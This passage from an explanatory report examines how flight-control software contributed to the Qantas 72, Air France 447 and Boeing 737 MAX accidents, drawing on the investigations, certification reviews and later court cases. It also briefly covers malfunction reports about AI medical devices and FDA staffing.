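Injury and malfunction reports about other AI devices need the same caution. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. The company has an interest in that conclusion and did not fully explain what went wrong in each case, but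 some of the reports may well have concerned how data was displayed rather than the AI.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is incomplete. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the agency compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms, so it can miss a product whose maker describes the software in other words. The list had 1,357 entries when Reuters published its investigation and 1,614 by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

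Current and former FDA staff told Reuters that about 15 of 40 AI scientists in a key unit that checks these products left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that the workload of some reviewers nearly doubled. The health department replied that the FDA holds AI to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting specialists.

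## Two Airbus A330 failures: Qantas 72 and Air France 447

Investigators of two accidents involving the Airbus A330, a large twin-engine airliner, had the second-by-second records that are missing from the TruDi cases. In October 2008, the flight computers of Qantas flight 72 twice pushed the nose down over the Indian Ocean, throwing people against the cabin ceiling. Eight months later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died.

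### What the computers do

An autopilot does the routine flying by moving the controls to follow the height and course the crew select. A companion system, the autothrust, manages engine power. The autopilot disconnects with a loud alarm if its data sources differ too much on an important measurement, such as airspeed.

*Fly-by-wire* is a separate system that keeps working when the autopilot is off. In a conventional airliner, mechanical parts carry the pilot's movements to the hydraulics that move the control surfaces. In an A330, the pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers turn that movement into electrical commands. Three primary computers and two secondary ones share the work, and one of the primary computers acts as master, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) in its final report on Qantas 72, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008*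 (2011).

These computers also limit what a pilot can command. One of the most important limits is on the *angle of attack*, the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical value the wing stalls and loses lift. An A330 normally cruises at an angle of attack of about 2° or 3°. The computers apply one of three sets of rules, called *control laws*, depending on what has failed:

| Control law | When it applies | Limits on the pilot |
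|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything needed is working | The computers limit angle of attack, pitch, bank, speed and the load on the aircraft. It will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. |
| Alternate | After some failures, such as conflicting airspeeds | Some limits remain, but the stall protection is gone. A stall warning sounds instead. |
| Direct | After further failures | None. The control surfaces move in proportion to the stick. |

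Airbus engineers wrote these rules by hand in a graphical specification language, without using machine learning. A tool then translated much of the specification into code.

### False readings on Qantas 72

Qantas 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft had three air data units, which process readings from external sensors and pass them to other systems. At 12:40 local time, in smooth air at 37,000 feet, one of these units began sending *spikes*, wrong values that each lasted less than a second. Its processor was probably attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another. The unit did not mark its angle-of-attack data as invalid, so the flight computers received the spikes as genuine readings.

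The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the fault began, and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. Two minutes later the nose dropped.

The flight computers had a filter to stop false readings. For most measurements they use the median of the three values, so one wild value has no effect. Airbus did not use the median for angle of attack because one sensor is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, with the third as a check. In simplified form, the filter worked like this:

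1. The computers compared all three readings with their median 25 times a second.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average of the readings in use, without checking it for a sudden jump or comparing it with the median first.

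This handled a single spike, which would be over before step 4, and a lasting fault, which step 3 would catch. But if one short spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended, the computers accepted the second spike as valid.

Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulator. The correct angle was 2.3° and the second spike was 50.6°, so the average was (50.6 + 2.3) / 2, or about 26°, compared with a usual range of 1° to 10°. Two protections responded together. The stall protection moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that control pitch, 4° nose-down. Another, meant to counter a tendency for the nose to rise at high speed, added 6°.

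The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The nose reached 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft descended 690 feet before he could begin climbing back to his assigned height. A second, weaker dive followed at 12:45. By then the computers were switching to alternate law, which removed the stall protection and left only the other 6° of nose-down command.

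### Why three sensors did not prevent it

The other two air data units worked normally throughout the flight. The median of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3° is 2.3°, so the computers had enough information to reject the false value. They accepted it because step 4 briefly skipped the comparison.

Airbus had introduced this weakness while correcting another. During a 1991 test flight of the A340, a four-engine aircraft with much the same systems, both right-hand sensors temporarily gave wrong readings, and an earlier version of the filter rejected the correct reading from the left-hand sensor. Airbus then redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second period.

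Airbus's safety assessment listed the kind of failure that later occurred, a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". But the engineers identified only one way it could happen, which was two air data units sending false data at the same time. They calculated the probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus knew that spikes in the data occurred but had seen very few on any one flight, and the units' manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a possible fault.

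The ATSB concluded that the engineers could probably have found the weakness by systematically testing every type of input, especially when the filter changed modes. It acknowledged that this would be difficult for a whole flight control system, but thought it more reasonable for a small change to a critical part.

Qantas 72 was the only known case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That rate met the certification standard for a failure of this severity, but was about 36 times Airbus's target of one per billion flight hours. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event, but the risk calculation could not have given the true risk because it had left out the type of fault that caused the accident.

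### Injuries and repairs

At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and people not wearing belts were injured more often and more severely.

The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. The captain flew by hand, using the standby instruments, while warnings continued to sound. Switching off the faulty unit's air data would have prevented the dives, but the crew had received no message instructing them to do so.

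Airbus issued a procedure for this eight days after the accident. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds. Airbus also replaced the filter with one that has no 1.2-second period and rejects a unit whose readings keep jumping. Qantas had an interim version of the new filter on all its A330s by November 2009.

### Four minutes on Air France 447

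Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in July 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres.

The failure began in the *Pitot probes*, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate speed. Ice crystals probably blocked them. In the BEA's example for this aircraft model, a blockage makes the indicated speed fall from 272 knots to 97 and the indicated height fall by about 300 feet, although the aircraft's actual speed and height have not changed. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

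The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were at the controls. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the autothrust disconnect at 35,000 feet. The copilot on the right takes the controls and pulls the nose up. The speed shown on the left falls from about 275 knots to 60. The computers switch to alternate law, which has no stall protection. |
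| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". The nose rises to 11° above the horizon. |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot increases thrust and pulls the nose up again. The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The stall warning stops within seconds, after sounding for 54 seconds. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
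| About 2:12:17 | The pilot pushes the nose down. The speed readings return and the stall warning starts again. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. |

The pilot had little room for error after the autopilot disconnected, because the angle of attack in cruise is only about 1.5° below the level that sets off the stall warning. As he continued to pull back, the horizontal stabilizer, the large movable surface that carries the elevators, shifted from 3° to 13° nose-up and stayed there until the end of the flight. The computers normally make this adjustment automatically, even in alternate law.

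During the fall, the nose was only about 15° above the horizon, but the angle of attack was more than 40° because the aircraft was dropping so fast. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, so the pilots had to infer it from other signs.

The stall warning could also have misled the pilots. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. Airbus designed it this way to prevent false alarms when the airflow is too slow for the sensors to work properly. On Air France 447, the warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot pushed the nose down, which is how to recover from a stall, the measured speeds rose enough to be valid and the warning came back. A pilot could easily have concluded that pushing the nose down was making things worse.

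### Crew error, design and training

The BEA's summary of the causes has six items, and five of them concern the crew. The copilot at the controls destabilized a flyable aircraft with his nose-up inputs, and nobody connected the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that failure. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but the first copilot's correction was too small. The other copilot took over the controls at 2:11:37, but the first took them back almost immediately, and neither announced what he was doing. The crew did not recognize the stall, so they never took the action that could have ended it.

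The case against the design begins with the probes, which Airbus and Air France already knew were deficient, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. A programme to modify them began two days before the crash. The European Aviation Safety Agency had confirmed that probe icing was a serious failure, but decided not to make replacing the probes mandatory. The false speeds, the lack of an angle-of-attack reading and the intermittent stall warning also made the situation harder to understand.

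Training may help explain the nose-up inputs. The BEA reports that pilots learn to fear flying too fast about as much as a stall, although drag makes a modern airliner very unlikely to reach a dangerous speed. A pilot who has no reliable speed reading and worries about going too fast has a reason to raise the nose. The captain had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator, but the stall exercises in his training record were on other Airbus models.

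Both explanations have good evidence. The BEA's account strongly supports the view that the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. But one pilot's poor handling does not fully account for the crash, because the captain, with almost 11,000 flying hours, and the copilot on the left, with about 6,500, also failed to identify the stall. The BEA's 41 recommendations covered certification, cockpit design and airline oversight, as well as pilot training.

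### The criminal case

French courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible for the crash of Flight 447. Razomua's *17 years after AF447 disaster* (2026) reports that investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but prosecutors appealed and the companies went on trial in 2022. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both, finding no proof that their conduct directly caused the crash.

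On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" (The Standard, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026) and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The companies deny criminal liability and blame pilot error (Daily Sabah, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*). Both said they would appeal to France's highest court (Newswav, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*). Airbus argued that the ruling contradicted both the prosecutors' submissions and the earlier acquittal.

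The ruling is hard to reconcile with the BEA's list of causes, which gives a lot of space to the crew. But the BEA was not assigning legal blame, and a court can hold companies responsible for leaving pilots unprepared, even if those pilots then made mistakes.

### Acting on bad data or handing over control

In both accidents, an A330's sensors gave false readings, but the computers responded in opposite ways. On Qantas 72, the computers accepted a false value and acted on it, much as Boeing's MCAS later did, and for about two seconds the captain could not overrule them. On Air France 447, the computers correctly detected that the speed readings were unreliable and stopped using them. The pilots then had full control, but they had to fly by hand at high altitude without the usual protection, which they had little preparation for. CAPA's *ATSB releases second report into Qantas A330-303 in-flight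 upset* (2009) reports that the Australian investigators played down any link between the two accidents.

Both aircraft had three sensors to compare. On Qantas 72, only one unit failed, so a comparison with the other two could have exposed the fault. On Air France 447, the same ice affected several probes. A vote among three sensors works only if most of them are right, and a shared cause such as ice can make most of them wrong.

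Computers that reject doubtful readings more readily are less likely to act on false ones, but they also hand control to the crew more often, sometimes unnecessarily. A handover is safer only if the pilots can manage what follows, and pilots who rarely fly by hand may lose the skill to do so.

### The safety record of automated aircraft

The best argument for this automation is that modern airliners seldom crash. Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations, and its *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* credits the third generation's navigation displays and terrain warnings with reducing crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. The fourth generation, which began with the A320 in 1988 and includes the A330, added fly-by-wire and limits on what pilots can command.

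Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control is 90% lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation aircraft. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 257 million flights by the end of 2023, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

It is less certain how much of this is due to flight computers. Airbus makes fourth-generation aircraft, so it has an interest in the answer. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in their engines, instruments and age, and the airlines that fly them may have better training and maintenance. In *Fatal Accidents*, Airbus itself credits continuous small improvements as well as each new generation. A fairer test would compare aircraft of similar age, flown by similar airlines on similar routes, with and without the limits.

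The figures also leave out some failures. *Airbus Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aircraft Accidents* includes only accidents that killed someone or resulted in the loss of the aircraft. Qantas 72 did neither, so its 119 injuries would not count. Air France 447 does count, but Airbus plots the loss-of-control rate as a ten-year moving average, so the 2009 crash is not in the averages for 2019 onward.

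Even so, an accident rate for the whole fleet is a better guide to automation's overall effect on deaths than any single crash, because it reflects both the stalls that the computers prevented and the fatal accidents that automation helps to cause.

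## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Ten years after Qantas 72, false readings from one angle-of-attack sensor again led flight software to push an airliner's nose down, this time within minutes of take-off. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs, a model that had been in service only since May 2017.

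### Why larger engines needed new software

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, an airliner that dates from 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certified the MAX, published a technical review when it let the plane fly again after the crashes. According to that review (FAA, 2020), the new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward than on the previous 737. This made the control column feel too light to pull back in tight turns and close to a stall. US rules require a heavier pull in those conditions so that pilots don't drift into a stall without noticing. The MAX rarely flies that way, but Boeing could not get it certified without fixing this.

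Boeing chose software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). News reports often call it an anti-stall system, but its purpose was to make the column feel heavier. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The original version worked like this:

1. The flight computer in use read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
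2. MCAS acted only if the autopilot was off, the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) were up, and the angle was above a threshold that depended on airspeed.
3. It then moved the stabilizer at 0.27° a second, by up to 2.5° at low speed and less at high speed. A full movement took 2.5 / 0.27, or about nine seconds.
4. When the angle of attack fell again, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
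5. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. Releasing the switches reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS began another full movement.

MCAS, which used fixed rules, was separate from the autopilot and worked only when a pilot was flying by hand.

Step 5 made a false reading dangerous. In a real high-angle manoeuvre, the reading soon dropped and MCAS stopped. If a broken sensor kept the reading high, MCAS acted once and then waited. But even a brief stabilizer correction by the pilot reset the software, and MCAS acted again. Each new command moved the stabilizer by the same amount, however far it had already moved.

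### How many activations reach the limit

A scale in the cockpit shows the stabilizer's position in units of about one degree, with zero close to the nose-down limit. The flight recorders put it at 6.1 units on Lion Air 610 and 4.6 on Ethiopian 302 just before MCAS first acted. If the pilots had only tapped the switches between activations, the positions would have been:

| | Start | After one | After two | After three |
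|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | Limit |
| Ethiopian 302 | 4.6 | 2.1 | Limit | |

The stabilizer would have reached the limit in about 33 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 22 seconds on the Ethiopian one, including the five-second pauses.

Longer corrections help, but the pilots' switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. On the Lion Air flight, five seconds of nose-up trim moved it 0.9 units. At that rate, undoing a full activation takes about 14 seconds. A pilot who corrected for five seconds each time would have delayed reaching the limit by only one activation on either flight.

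Pulling the column back raises the nose with the elevators, but after MCAS had activated several times, the elevators could not overcome the stabilizer. Pulling back normally also triggers a switch that stops automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had MCAS bypass this switch because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling. The remaining defence was a pair of cutout switches on the centre console, which disconnected the trim motor. The pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer.

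### The Lion Air flight that recovered

The same aircraft had nearly the same emergency the evening before the crash. Mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October. The replacement read 21° too high because it was miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and the mechanics did not detect the error.

As the aircraft took off for Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the 737's stall warning, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. After the flaps came up, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and left it off. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand, with the stall warning active for the whole flight.

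The crew recorded some of the faults in the maintenance log but omitted the stall warning and their use of the cutout switches. Mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked important clues.

This flight showed that the fault was survivable, but the FAA concluded from it that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could work out the problem and stop it with existing procedures. That was a lot to infer from one success, especially since an extra pilot was riding in the cockpit.

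### Lion Air 610

The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning. Times are local, and the last three are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:20:33 | The first officer calls for the captain to raise the nose. Two seconds later, the captain's column begins to shake. |
| 6:20:44 | The first officer reports that the airspeed displays disagree. Half a minute later, the altitudes disagree too. |
| 6:21:52 | The first officer asks air traffic control for somewhere to hold and reports a "flight control problem". |
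| 6:22:33 | The flaps reach the fully retracted position. MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down for about 10 seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. |
| 6:22:44 | The captain, who has just asked for the flaps again, trims nose-up for five seconds. The aircraft loses about 600 feet. |
| 6:25 | The crew retract the flaps again, and MCAS resumes. Over the next six minutes, the captain counters it more than 20 times. |
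| 6:31 | The captain hands control to the first officer, whose corrections are too short to undo each activation. |
| 6:32 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, but the pilots could not have known this because their manuals did not cover the software. They were also busy with false airspeed warnings and repeated calls from air traffic control. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed but got no response. Neither pilot identified the moving stabilizer as the main problem or used the cutout switches.

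Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to use the cutout switches if this happened, and told Boeing to address the software. The agency let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. That December, the FAA estimated in a risk analysis that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but still crashed. This timeline, in local time, is based on the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019).

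| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | Just after take-off, the left angle-of-attack reading begins to rise to 74.5°, while the right one stays near 15°. The captain's column shakes. |
| 8:39:55 | The autopilot disconnects after about half a minute of use. The flaps are retracting. |
| 8:40:00 | MCAS moves the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. The pilots trim briefly, to 2.4. |
| 8:40:20 | MCAS acts again, and the stabilizer reaches 0.4. The pilots trim back to 2.3. |
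| 8:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cutout switches, and the captain agrees. MCAS's next command has no effect. |
| 8:41:46 | The captain asks about the trim. The first officer tries the manual wheel and says it is not working. |
| 8:43:11 | With the electric trim working again, the pilots make two very short nose-up corrections. |
| 8:43:20 | MCAS moves the stabilizer from 2.3 to 1.0 in five seconds. The nose drops steeply, and the recording ends less than half a minute later. |

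The cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer well short of its original position. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed. At that speed, the force of the air on the tail makes the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. The crew probably turned the electric trim back on because they could not hold the nose up any other way, but that also turned MCAS back on.

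Other countries began grounding the MAX within a day of the second crash. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes.

### Design decisions that relied on one another

The best account of how Boeing arrived at this design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It is partisan, since the committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but its sources are unusually good because the staff had received about 600,000 pages of records.

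Boeing originally designed MCAS only for tight turns at high speed. That version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6°, and it activated only when both g-force and angle of attack were high. In early 2016, late in development, flight tests showed that the control column was also too light near a low-speed stall. The tail has less effect at low speed, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5°, more than four times the original. They also removed the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall produces little extra g-force. Without that condition, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS.

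Certification rules sort failures by severity. A "major" failure adds to the crew's work or reduces the safety margin. A "catastrophic" failure could destroy the aircraft, and the rules require that no single fault be able to cause one. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which allowed the company to rely on one sensor and skip some of the detailed failure analysis that a higher rating would have required.

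That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would recognize an unwanted movement in about one second and begin to correct it within another three. MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.27° a second, which comes to 1.1° in four seconds and the full 2.5° in ten. The committee's investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the outcome "catastrophic", but Boeing did not revise the assumption.

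The NTSB later found a further weakness in Boeing's tests, which simulated an unwanted movement of the stabilizer without the sensor failure that might cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stall warning and makes the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. In both crashes the pilots were already dealing with these alarms when MCAS first acted, whereas the test pilots had to deal only with the stabilizer.

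Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual partly because it expected a malfunction to look like a *runaway stabilizer*, a failure that pilots already had a checklist for. Boeing also had a commercial reason. It wanted 737 pilots to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator sessions, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required. Employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older trim system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and training. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual, and the FAA agreed.

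Boeing had also intended every MAX to display a message, "AOA DISAGREE", when the two angle-of-attack sensors' readings differed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. The message might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor the night before the Lion Air crash, though the pilots would not have learned from it to use the cutout switches.

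| Boeing's assumption | What relied on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots would respond within four seconds. | The "major" rating | Several alarms competed for their attention. |
| An unwanted activation was no worse than "major". | The use of one sensor | Repeated activations overpowered the elevators. |
| Pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer. | Leaving MCAS out of the manual | The stabilizer stopped and started, unlike a typical runaway. |
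| A message would reveal a sensor disagreement. | Finding a bad sensor quickly | The message did not work on most aircraft. |

Boeing left MCAS out of the manual because it expected pilots to respond quickly without knowing about the system, but not knowing about it was likely to slow them down. Each decision might have been tolerable if the others had been sound. If MCAS had used two sensors, for example, a single bad reading need not have activated it, and a slow response would have mattered much less.

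Few people at Boeing seem to have had an overview of these dependencies. According to the committee's staff, even the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. MCAS also failed to meet Boeing's own design requirements, which included not interfering with recovery from a dive.

### The dispute over the crews

Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash:

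1. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong, although they followed industry guidelines.
2. Because of those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the other alarms, reliance on one sensor seemed acceptable.
3. That design made MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.
4. Manuals and training did not cover MCAS.
5. The AOA DISAGREE message did not work.
6. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor.
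7. Mechanics did not detect the error when they installed it, and investigators could not establish that they had tested it properly.
8. The previous crew left important details out of the log.
9. The pilots could not manage the alarms, the repeated activations and the radio calls. This was partly because the situation was difficult and partly because of weaknesses in flying by hand, using checklists and communicating, some of which had already appeared in training.

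Most of the list concerns design and certification, but it also includes failures by the airline, a repair shop and both crews. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said it confirmed Boeing's "failure to ensure a safe design" and the FAA's inadequate oversight.

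The Ethiopian investigators took a narrower view and did not include the crew's performance as a cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes their finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading.

The American and French investigators who had assisted the Ethiopian investigators objected to the final report. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopians left them out of the report. It agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to reduce thrust. France's BEA also thought that the crew's actions before MCAS first activated deserved more attention. Both organizations complained that the Ethiopians had ignored or suppressed information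 from the flight recorders, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

They also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. In further comments, the NTSB (2023) maintained that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane.

Both sides had some stake in the findings. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had designed and certified the aircraft. The recorder data support part of each account. Longer trim corrections before the cutout, and less thrust, would have made the aircraft much easier to control, and the Lion Air crew of 28 October had survived a similar failure. But the crews' mistakes are also evidence against the design, because Boeing had designed MCAS on the assumption that ordinary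 pilots would make those trim corrections promptly, and two crews in less than five months did not.

Even if Boeing was mostly at fault, the crew's mistakes are worth studying because airlines can use the findings to improve training for failures unrelated to MCAS. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, argued that investigators should have explored many more issues to understand why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

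### The repair

The FAA let the MAX return to service in the United States on 18 November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. They identified seven problems, and Boeing had to correct all of them:

- **One sensor.** MCAS now compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light.
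- **Repeated activation.** MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Using the trim switches no longer resets it. The angle must first fall well below the threshold.
- **Too much authority.** MCAS must stop while the elevators can still control the aircraft, so a pilot can fly level by using the column alone.
- **Reliance on the crew.** Boeing revised or added procedures, and pilots must complete special training, including time in a simulator. The runaway stabilizer checklist now covers movement that stops and starts.
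- **The missing message.** AOA DISAGREE works on every MAX, whether or not the airline bought the gauge. It appears when the sensors differ by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds.
- **Other computer faults.** Each of the two flight computers now checks the other's trim commands and can block a wrong one. Reviewers had found a very unlikely fault that could move the stabilizer without any sensor error.
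- **Sensor maintenance.** Repair shops must make an independent final check of the calibration, and airlines had to test both sensors on every MAX before it flew again.

The review also found that some stabilizer wiring on the MAX violated a 2007 rule on keeping wires apart, so Boeing had to reroute it.

These changes prevent the sequence of events that caused both crashes. A sensor that read 21° or 59° higher than the other, as in the two accidents, would now disable MCAS. Boeing said in its 2019 statement on the Indonesian investigators' final report that the software changes would prevent those flight control conditions "from ever happening again".

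With only two sensors, though, the computers can detect that one is wrong but not which one. The A330 has three, so its computers can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two. Disabling MCAS is a reasonable response because the MAX can fly without it. FAA tests found that the aircraft's stall behaviour was acceptable with MCAS on or off, and the lighter control column matters only in unusual manoeuvres. But a false reading can still set off the stall warning. In 2022 Congress required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning. For MAXs already flying, the deadline is three years after the FAA certifies the largest version, the 737-10.

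### The criminal case

Nobody has gone to prison over the crashes. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The charge did not accuse Boeing of killing anyone. The same day, prosecutors filed an agreement to postpone the prosecution and drop it if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts described in the charge and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors later charged Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

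Families of the victims challenged the agreement because prosecutors had negotiated it without consulting them. Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, ruled that this had violated their rights but he had no power to change the terms. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off another 737 MAX in flight. The agreement was due to expire two days later, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog on which the families' lawyer wrote about the case.

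That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the department chose not to prosecute, in exchange for $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that the money covers fines, compensation for families, and spending on safety and quality within Boeing. It also reports that Boeing may choose its own compliance consultant, whereas previous proposals had involved an independent monitor.

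O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he had no authority to refuse the dismissal (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). The families appealed. They lost on 31 March 2026, when three Fifth Circuit judges held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted them adequately about the 2025 deal. The judges also held that Boeing's breach of the 2021 agreement had made any challenge to it pointless, and that the law on victims' rights did not let the court review whether dropping the case was in the public interest.

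In April the families asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case. They argued that the ruling gave companies a loophole, letting them protect a badly negotiated agreement from challenge by breaking it (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new deal.

### Civil verdicts

Boeing has settled nearly all of the dozens of civil lawsuits on confidential terms. Three Ethiopian cases have produced jury verdicts, listed in La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026):

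| Date | Awarded to | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A victim's widower | $28.45 million |
| May 2026 | The family of Samya Stumo, aged 24 | $49.5 million |
| August 2026 | The family of Michael Ryan, a UN engineer | $29 million |

Boeing has accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, so these juries decided only how much it should pay. They did not need to divide the blame among Boeing's engineers, its managers, the FAA and the pilots. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, who also led the appeal in the criminal case, heard the company admit full responsibility in open court.

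### Changes to certification

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the original MAX complied with the rules. The House committee's staff saw two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the rules needed fixing. They especially criticized delegation, under which Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

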